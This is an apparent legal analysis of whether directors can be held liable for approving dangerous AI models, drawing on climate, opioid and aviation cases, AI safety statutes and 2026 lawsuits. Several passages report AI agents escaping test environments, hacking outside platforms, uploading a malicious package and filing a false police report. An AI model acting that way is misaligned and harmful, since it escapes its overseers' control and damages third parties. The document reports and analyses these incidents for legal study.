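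A declaration would have needed no supervision, but Trower could not see what legitimate purpose it would serve. He thought courts should not express views with no legal effect about directors' conduct, and that shareholders who want to express such views can vote at a general meeting. Newey said Trower's comments on both remedies "make good sense".

That seems to underrate declarations a little. A board would probably change a plan that a court had declared unlawful, and investors would certainly notice. Shareholders do have a remedy in voting, since English law lets a simple majority remove a director. But people outside the company have no vote, and shareholders who expect to profit from a danger to the public have little reason to vote a director out over it.

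### What damages can do

Damages avoid the problem of supervision, because the judge sets a sum and can easily tell whether the directors have paid it. But no one can claim damages until the company has suffered a loss, and directors can rarely pay more than a small part of a very large one.

Section 145 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a company reimburse directors for their legal expenses in a derivative suit, but not for the damages, because the company would then be paying itself. The company can, however, buy insurance that covers the damages. English law has similar rules. In practice, insurers usually pay up to the policy limit, and directors must pay anything above it themselves. Boeing's settlement recovered about 1% of what the crashes had cost the company, and AmerisourceBergen's recovered less than 2% of what it had agreed to pay over opioids.

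Insurance also gives both sides a reason to avoid a trial. Directors' policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only after a court has made a final finding of it. Shareholders who prove bad faith at trial may therefore lose insurance money that they could have collected by settling beforehand. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything from their own pockets.

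Insurers may not be able to cover the company's own liability for an AI catastrophe either. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI developers, cites Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors. Anthropic said the harm could be so great that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite it.

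Injured people get nothing from a derivative suit and may wait years for the result of their own claims. Two Colorado counties and the city of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for the costs of climate change. Eight years later, the US Supreme Court was still considering whether state law allows such claims (Donovan 2026, *Big Oil on Trial*).

If the harm bankrupts the company, a bankruptcy trustee or liquidator takes over the claim against its directors and uses any money recovered to pay creditors, who can include injured people with claims against the company. The victims then have a better chance of receiving some of the directors' money than if the company had survived. But they share it with the company's other creditors, and the directors have no more money to pay out than before. If a catastrophe also destroyed the courts, nobody could sue. The threat of damages therefore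 gives directors no extra reason to avoid the very worst outcomes.

### Whether liability makes companies safer

The usual argument for liability is that it makes directors more careful beforehand, even if it compensates almost nobody afterwards. For a rough idea of how much difference it could make, suppose a director of the $100 billion company in the earlier example owns $5 million of its shares and has $10 million of other wealth. If the release goes well, the shares gain 20% and the director makes $1 million. If it ends in catastrophe, the shares become worthless.

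Without liability, the release is a good bet for the director, as it is for the company, if the probability of catastrophe is below one in six. Suppose instead that after a catastrophe a court would certainly take the director's other $10 million, and that no insurer would pay. The director would then risk $15 million to make $1 million, and the release would be a good bet only below one in 16. Liability makes the director more cautious than the shareholders would like, but not nearly cautious enough for the public, whose limit in the example was about one in 250.

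Directors have insurance and might win in court, which weakens the deterrent effect. But most people would fear losing everything far more than they would enjoy an extra million dollars. A lawsuit also takes years and exposes private emails, even if the insurer pays.

Liability probably works better at getting directors to take precautions that require almost no effort. Reading a safety report, or asking what a regulator's notice was about, takes an hour or two, and even a small chance of an embarrassing lawsuit is reason enough to do it. But that chance is a weak reason to give up a profitable product. Oversight suits are therefore more likely to reduce neglect than to stop a board from knowingly taking a large risk.

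There is little evidence on how derivative suits affect companies. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states made these suits harder to bring, which allowed researchers to compare companies before and after the change. *Governance by Litigation* (Appel 2019) found that companies in those states adopted more rules that protect managers from shareholders. This suggests that derivative suits influence boards, but it doesn't show whether they prevent accidents.

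Some companies have had serious accidents after agreeing to safety reforms in a settlement. Massey set up its safety committee to settle a derivative suit, and the Upper Big Branch explosion followed. Boeing's 2021 settlement required regular safety reports to the board, and the door plug blew out a little over two years later. These cases are a biased sample, because when a company's reforms work, there is no second disaster or lawsuit, and few people hear about the first settlement. A fair test would compare accident rates at similar companies with and without such settlements. Until someone does that, the claim that settlement reforms make products safer is plausible but unproven.

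### Milieudefensie's suit against Shell

Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, avoided company law by suing Shell, rather than its directors, for endangering the public. Dutch law lets some organisations sue on behalf of a general interest, so Milieudefensie did not have to be a shareholder, show that Shell had lost money or persuade a judge that it cared about Shell's success. It also did not matter whether Shell's directors honestly thought their strategy was good for the company.

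The claim rested on an unwritten rule of Dutch civil law that people and companies must take due care not to harm others. In 2021, The Hague District Court interpreted that rule in light of human rights and climate science and ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. ClientEarth later relied on that order.

The order largely avoided the problem that later defeated ClientEarth's request for an injunction. It required a result that anyone could check by measuring emissions, and left Shell free to decide how to achieve it. But the court had to justify the figure it chose, and that justification became the order's weak point on appeal.

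On 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal set the order aside. It agreed with Milieudefensie that Shell owes the public a duty to limit its emissions. For Scope 1 and 2 emissions, it thought Shell's existing target was strict enough that it did not expect a breach. For Scope 3, which covers customers' use of Shell's products, it found too little scientific agreement on how large a cut any one oil company must make, and a judge cannot work out Shell's share from a global cut of 45%.

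The appeal judges also doubted that a Scope 3 order would help the climate. Shell resells a lot of fuel that other companies produce, so it could comply by reselling less of it. Other sellers would then supply those customers, who would burn just as much fuel.

The order ClientEarth sought was too vague for a court to supervise, while the one Milieudefensie sought specified a number that experts did not agree on. A claimant who wants to stop a danger that many companies contribute to may have to propose an order that is both precise enough to supervise and supported by expert agreement, and then show that competitors will not replace whatever the defendant gives up.

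Milieudefensie appealed again, and in October 2026 Shell was defending itself before the Dutch Supreme Court, according to Donovan. No ruling was known as of early December. Milieudefensie has also brought a similar case against the bank ING. Its *De eerste overwinning in onze Klimaatzaak tegen ING!* (2026) reports that a court has accepted the group's right to sue.

An order to account for a danger may be easier to defend than an order to reduce it by a set percentage, because the judge does not have to choose the percentage. *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026) describes a Paris court's ruling on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas.

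### The suit to freeze AI development

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court to stop a danger that is still mostly in the future. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders they want. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable ones.

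The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated rounds;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
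- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that might slip out of their developers' control.

The nonprofits also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the public's health, safety or use of property.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the companies. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also describe how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and how OpenAI discovered the hack only days later.

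The companies had not answered in court by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment to the press and the others did not immediately respond. No ruling was known as of early December.

Like Milieudefensie, the nonprofits do not need to show a loss to the companies or bad faith by their directors. But California lets private parties sue under this law only if they themselves have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*). That may count as such a loss. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because its staff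 had spent time countering one of Aetna's policies, separately from preparing the lawsuit.

It will be harder to persuade a judge to stop a whole line of research. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the complaint gives good evidence that advanced AI has safety and control problems, but makes a much weaker case for this injunction. He points out that a company can control a system adequately without fully understanding it, as with many medicines. The executives' warnings help show that the danger is real, but Shell's directors had also acknowledged a serious risk, and Trower still wanted proof that their response was wrong. The nonprofits, too, will have to show that the companies' safeguards are inadequate and that the law lets a court impose a freeze for that reason.

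The freeze is worded much more clearly than ClientEarth's injunction, since it specifies what the companies must not do. But a judge would still need a way to measure capability. A new model might be better than its predecessor at programming but worse at biology, and the parties would argue about whether it was "more capable". The ban on autonomous research raises a similar problem, because engineers use AI tools for everything from correcting a line of code to planning experiments.

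Other developers could also keep building AI, much as other fuel sellers could replace Shell. The nonprofits have reduced this problem by suing five leading companies at once, but a California court cannot stop development everywhere. If the other developers soon caught up, the order would at most have delayed development for a while.

#### Suits by public officials

State officials have brought narrower cases. California's Attorney General is suing OpenAI under the same competition law and the state's nuisance law over the July attack, which lasted about two and a half days. He wants an injunction, an order to remove the danger, and civil penalties. He does not have to show that the state lost money, and he has to prove a specific event rather than a forecast. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted that it had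 lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A judge who finds those facts proved could order better containment and monitoring without deciding whether AI will ever destroy civilisation.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal. A court would find it very hard to supervise that condition, since neither engineers nor philosophers agree on how to tell when a model meets it.

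Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. No court had ordered the pause, and the July attack had already given OpenAI other reasons to stop, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuit influenced the decision.

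## How the reasoning applies to a board that approves a dangerous AI model

Suppose a Delaware company based in California has trained a model more capable than anything it has sold before. Its safety staff report that, in tests, the model guided people with little training through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. The safeguards meant to block such requests failed about one time in twenty. The staff think an attack could kill thousands of people, but they disagree about how likely one is. The company releases the model. A year later, a small group uses it to make and spread a virus. Victims' claims and a government ban destroy most of the company's value, and a shareholder brings a derivative suit against the directors.

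The company's charter exempts directors from damages for carelessness, and no director has a conflict of interest. The shareholder therefore has to show bad faith, which depends on how the directors responded to the report and whether they knowingly broke a law.

### What the AI safety laws require

AmerisourceBergen's shareholders could point to a statute that required the company to stop suspicious shipments. Statutes now apply to AI developers too, but the American ones mostly require a company to have a safety policy, follow it, and report accidents.

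California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

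The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The virus in the example meets this definition.

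SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. If a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that fails a particular test, the act makes that promise legally binding, but a company that promises only to weigh the risks can comply by weighing them and releasing the model.

New York's amended RAISE Act copies most of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. One provision resembles a licence because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. But the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contact details, so the company can file one even if its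 model is dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the danger itself by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It does not specify how much risk may remain, so a board could honestly misjudge what the Act requires.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
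|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own safety framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it in detail and comply with it | No duty to publish one |
| Before or at release | Publish summaries of risk assessments | The same, and have a disclosure statement on file | Evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | None | None | Not automatic, but the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
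| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws may miss some leading models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, which both states count. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is lower, at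 10²⁵ operations.

#### Could federal law override them?

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but not yet by statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts: an executive order in December 2025, a White House framework in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court.

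The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could have more effect because it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An earlier draft from its sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, called for a version that lets stricter state laws stand.

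If Congress preempted SB 53 without enacting a similar duty, it would remove the duty on which a shareholder's claim would rest. Directors' duties to their company would probably survive, because the bill preserves generally applicable law.

### Four versions of the decision

#### The board debates the report and lawfully releases the model

Suppose the directors spend two days on the report and question the staff who wrote it. They also hear from an outside expert who thinks the danger is small. They order some improvements to the safeguards and approve the release, partly because competitors are about to release similar models. The company complies with its framework.

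The closest Delaware precedent is the 2026 Boeing ruling, which dismissed a suit against directors who had received thorough safety reports. The shareholder would plead that the staff's report was a red flag. It is a much stronger warning than anything in Boeing's files because it describes how the disaster would happen. Zurn wrote that "Delaware law does not hold corporate fiduciaries liable merely because a general risk materialized", but the risk in the staff's report was specific.

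The claim would probably still fail at the outset. The directors took the warning seriously and decided to accept the risk, which is hard to describe as a conscious failure to do their job. To get further, the shareholder would need evidence that the debate was a pretence. For example, managers might have announced the launch date before the meeting, or the outside expert might never have seen the test results.

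The probability of disaster matters mainly as evidence of whether the directors honestly believed the release was good for the company. In the earlier worked example, the release stopped being a good bet for the company once the chance of catastrophe exceeded one in six. If the staff had agreed that the chance was one in two, the directors would have trouble explaining how they honestly held that belief.

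An English shareholder could sue for negligence instead, since English law does not let a company exempt its directors from liability for negligence. But after the Shell case, the shareholder would need expert evidence that no reasonable board could have approved the release. The staff's disagreement about the probability would help the directors in England, and also in Japan if the Supreme Court upholds the TEPCO ruling.

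#### The report never reaches the board

Suppose instead that a vice-president decides the report is too speculative and files it away, and the directors approve the release without hearing about it.

A court would probably let a shareholder's claim proceed if the company had no committee, schedule or rule for bringing model safety to the board. The boards of Blue Bell, and of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, had similar gaps, and courts let the claims against their directors proceed. The shareholder would use the minutes to show that the board did not regularly discuss catastrophic risk. Safety is at least as important to a company that sells only AI models as it was to Blue Bell, which sold only ice cream.

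The main authority against liability is a shareholder suit over SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had used its updates to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Cybersecurity counted as mission-critical for online service providers, according to Harvard University's essay on board oversight. The suit still failed because the shareholders had not pleaded specific facts showing bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*. An AI company's shareholder would have a better chance if a safety statute covered the model.

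The directors would be in a much stronger position if they had set up a sensible reporting system and the vice-president had bypassed it. AmSouth's directors won on similar facts. The shareholder could accuse the vice-president of breaching the oversight duty that officers themselves owe, which the Court of Chancery recognised in a 2023 case about McDonald's. But an impartial board would control that claim and might decide not to bring it.

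SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer's directors to justify knowing nothing about catastrophic risks. The company must give the employees responsible for these risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public. It must share their reports and its responses with the directors at least quarterly. If the company has no such channel, it is breaking the law, and the shareholder has good evidence that the board lacked a reporting system.

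A company could test and release a model between two quarterly reports. According to Zurn, Boeing's faster system after the MAX crashes aimed to tell the board or its safety committee about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable.

#### The release breaks a published policy but no statute

Now suppose the company has publicly promised not to release any model whose safeguards fail more than 1% of the time. The directors know the new model's safeguards fail 5% of the time, and they approve it anyway.

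If SB 53 covers the company and the model, and the promise is part of the framework, the directors have broken the statute as well as the policy. They have broken only the policy if the company or the model is too small for the act to cover, or if the company made the promise outside the framework, such as in a speech.

A Massey claim would then fail, because a company's promise is not positive law. In the nearest precedent, ClientEarth argued unsuccessfully that Shell's climate strategy was inadequate to reach the board's own net-zero target. The AI shareholder would have a stronger case on the facts, because one in twenty is plainly higher than one in a hundred. But the directors could reply that they had changed their minds, and a Delaware court would ask only whether they had done so in good faith.

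A court would probably dismiss the suit. The shareholder's chances improve if the records show that the directors never reconsidered the limit, or that the company kept advertising it after they had decided to break it. That advertising could also support a separate claim for misleading investors, like the one a federal judge allowed against Boeing's directors.

A company covered by SB 53 can avoid breaking its framework by changing it first. The act gives the company 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a board could apparently relax a limit in its framework and release the model on the same day. The act also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break.

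Some researchers want more precise promises. Kaplan describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for AI companies to adopt limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. If a company put this commitment in its framework, California could enforce it until the company changed the framework.

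#### The directors know that the release breaks a statute

Finally, suppose that a company covered by SB 53 has the one-in-a-hundred limit in its framework. Its lawyers warn the directors that the release would be illegal and could cost $1 million in penalties. The directors expect the company to gain $20 billion from the release, and they approve it.

The board's approval resembles the AmerisourceBergen case, but with clearer evidence of what the directors knew. The shareholder would bring a Massey claim, which would very probably survive a motion to dismiss and lead to a settlement. The penalty is only 0.005% of the expected gain, but the duty of loyalty forbids directors to accept the penalty in exchange for the gain.

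Only California's Attorney General can collect penalties under SB 53, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue. Neither rule should stop a derivative suit, because the shareholder would be enforcing the directors' duty to the company rather than either statute. Both acts also preserve remedies under other laws.

The directors could argue that they did not know the release was illegal. This would be plausible if the framework required only "appropriate" safeguards, or if their lawyers had advised them that federal law had displaced SB 53, but not after the warning in this example.

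The directors might do better by arguing that the illegality did not cause the loss. Suppose the company had broken New York's law by failing to file a disclosure statement. Filing its address and contact details would not have stopped the virus, so the shareholder could probably recover only the penalty and related costs. But if the company had respected its limit on faulty safeguards, it would not have released the model.

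### Incidents and evaluations as red flags

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures help show what could count as a red flag at an AI company, but they do not establish that directors of Anthropic or any other company breached a duty.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

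In October, the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported unintended actions on other real websites. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, who are suing to freeze AI development, cite a false report to the Philadelphia police and unpaid access to Georgia's vote-count data.

A shareholder who sued after a later disaster could easily show that the directors had a chance to learn of these incidents, since Anthropic published them. The shareholder would find it harder to show that the incidents were clear warnings of a corporate trauma. Anthropic called the impact of the October incidents minimal, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Directors who heard about that response could reasonably think managers were dealing with the problem.

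The usefulness of these warnings would also depend on the disaster. The incidents would be a clear warning if a model later caused enormous damage by attacking computers outside a test, but they would give little warning of the virus in the example, which people made by deliberately misusing a model.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint also alleges that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cyberattacks and similar events. Under Zurn's approach in the Boeing case, a large number of reports may make each one look routine, whereas weak warnings can combine into a strong one under McCormick's approach in the Regions Bank case. McCormick's approach seems better when the same safeguard keeps failing, because a thousand harmless escapes from test environments are good evidence that the environments don't work.

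#### An outside review

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, is a harder case. In October 2026 it assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

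The review probably wouldn't be a red flag for the models it covered, because METR thought the risk was low. It is closer to a "second-order red flag", Matera's term in *Algorithmic Oversight* for a sign that a company's monitoring may not be working. Matera was writing about companies that use AI to monitor their business, but the idea applies just as well to a company that monitors AI.

A board that approved a more capable model with the same safeguards also could not rely on METR's finding that the earlier models had been too limited to do much harm. The directors would need another reason to think the new model was safe, and a shareholder would want to see that reason in the minutes.

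Shareholders may struggle to obtain the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a shareholder who obtained such material would still have trouble proving that directors knew what it meant.

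Outside evaluators may nevertheless make warnings harder to ignore. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give them access comparable to what the company's own risk-assessment teams have, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. A written warning from one of them would resemble a regulator's letter, but without the same legal force.

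### What legal writers expect

Several writers think the oversight duty already applies to boards whose companies build or use AI. Stanford Law School's post focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system, with little human review, changes its own code or training so that each version is better at improving the next.

The argument starts from the premise that controlling a dangerous AI system is plausibly mission-critical for a company that depends on it. Some companies may disable permanent logs, or let a system change itself without human approval, because monitoring is expensive. The resulting lack of oversight is then a deliberate choice, and a court could find bad faith.

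The last step is doubtful. Managers usually make these technical choices, but the shareholder must prove what the directors knew. Saving money on monitoring may also be a business decision of the kind courts decline to review. The post partly accepts this, acknowledging that no court has classified AI safety as mission-critical and that a governance failure alone does not prove bad faith. Its argument is strongest when directors learn that a design will make the system impossible to monitor and go ahead without adequate controls.

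The post advises a company's lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a compliance obligation rather than a business risk. Doing so might help a later plaintiff prove what the directors knew, but it can't create a legal violation where no law applies.

Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, calls the decision to use or build AI a "Caremark event". He expects courts to judge companies' AI governance by the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. His main concern is businesses that use other companies' models. A court could consult the framework when deciding whether a board had a reasonable reporting system, but failing to follow voluntary guidance would not support a Massey claim.

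The judge in the SolarWinds case left room for directors to be liable for a lawful business risk in an extreme case, and Harvard University's essay suggests that AI could provide one. This seems right for a risk that could kill thousands of people and destroy the company. But the argument would help plaintiffs only against directors who had failed to monitor the risk, not against those who had debated it for two days.

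The case for treating model risk as business judgement comes mainly from court rulings rather than articles about AI. Judges dismissed the SolarWinds suit and the second Boeing suit, and Laster thought legislatures should deal with harm to outsiders. Matera likewise thinks AI leaves the legal standard unchanged and affects only the evidence of good faith. On this view, directors must make a genuine effort to supervise the people and systems they rely on, but they don't have to understand how a model works.

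These positions conflict less than they first appear to. A board that receives no safety reports risks liability under almost any of them, and a board that has considered good reports and broken no law is fairly safe. The outcome is least certain for a board that does nothing about a clear warning of a lawful danger.

#### Derivative suits over AI

As of early December 2026, there was no known derivative suit over catastrophic AI risk. Lawyers at the firm Akerman wrote in the Law360 article *Operational AI Washing* that they knew of no final Delaware decision applying the oversight duty to failures of AI governance.

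Shareholders have sued over how companies obtain training data. One suit alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored red flags that the company was unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). Another accuses Apple's directors and executives of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). Both suits had just been filed in California federal court when Law360 reported them, and no ruling in either was known.

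The Alphabet suit resembles an oversight claim, and the Apple suit resembles a Massey claim. They may show how judges treat what directors knew about technical decisions. But both depend on existing laws about copyright or biometric data, so neither is likely to settle what a board must do about a catastrophe that no law addresses. Alphabet is a Delaware company, but Apple is incorporated in California, so California law governs its directors' duties.

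### How well the older cases fit

An AI developer's directors would find it unusually hard to deny knowing about the danger, because AI executives discuss catastrophe in public. Kaplan, for example, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because of uncertainty about alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend). By contrast, TEPCO's engineers gave their warning privately, and AmerisourceBergen's directors denied that anything was wrong.

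But a public warning can also help the directors. Shell's openness about climate risk did not hurt its directors in court. The directors of an AI company could likewise say that they had told investors about the danger and spent years working on it. A warning is much stronger evidence that directors knew of a risk than that they responded to it in bad faith.

Internal test results are better evidence than ClientEarth's, because they concern a particular model on a particular date. ClientEarth had to challenge a strategy that would be carried out over decades, whereas a court in the AI example can ask what the directors knew about the failed safeguards on the day they voted.

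The lack of past disasters weakens the comparison with opioids. Directors who have approved ten models without a catastrophe may honestly stop worrying about alarming reports. That record should reassure them only to a limited extent, because even if each release had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a company would get through ten releases without one about 60% of the time. But a court would find it easy to believe that the directors were sincere.

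Experts also disagree more about AI than about climate change, where scientists have long records and tested models. Japan's High Court accepted disagreement among seismologists as a reason to wait for more research. In Delaware, disagreement would make a risky decision look like an honest judgement, provided the directors had not listened only to experts who agreed with them.

Founders' control makes it harder for other shareholders to vote directors out or sue them. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls the votes, so other shareholders cannot replace the board. Delaware judges sometimes intervene in disputes over founders' control. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the court blocked a share restructuring designed to preserve the control of Cloudflare's founders, and set a January hearing on Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares.

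Those disputes are about founders keeping power that other shareholders lack. When a company releases a profitable model, a founder's shares gain the same percentage as everyone else's, so the founder may have no conflict of interest for a court to examine. The Facebook case also shows that it is hard to prove directors lack independence by showing only that they admire a founder.

OpenAI has a different structure, in which a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated in 2025, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. They therefore could not defend approving the dangerous model on the grounds that it was profitable. They could still argue that the release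 served the mission, for example because a less careful competitor would otherwise lead the field. A court would then have to decide whether they honestly believed that.
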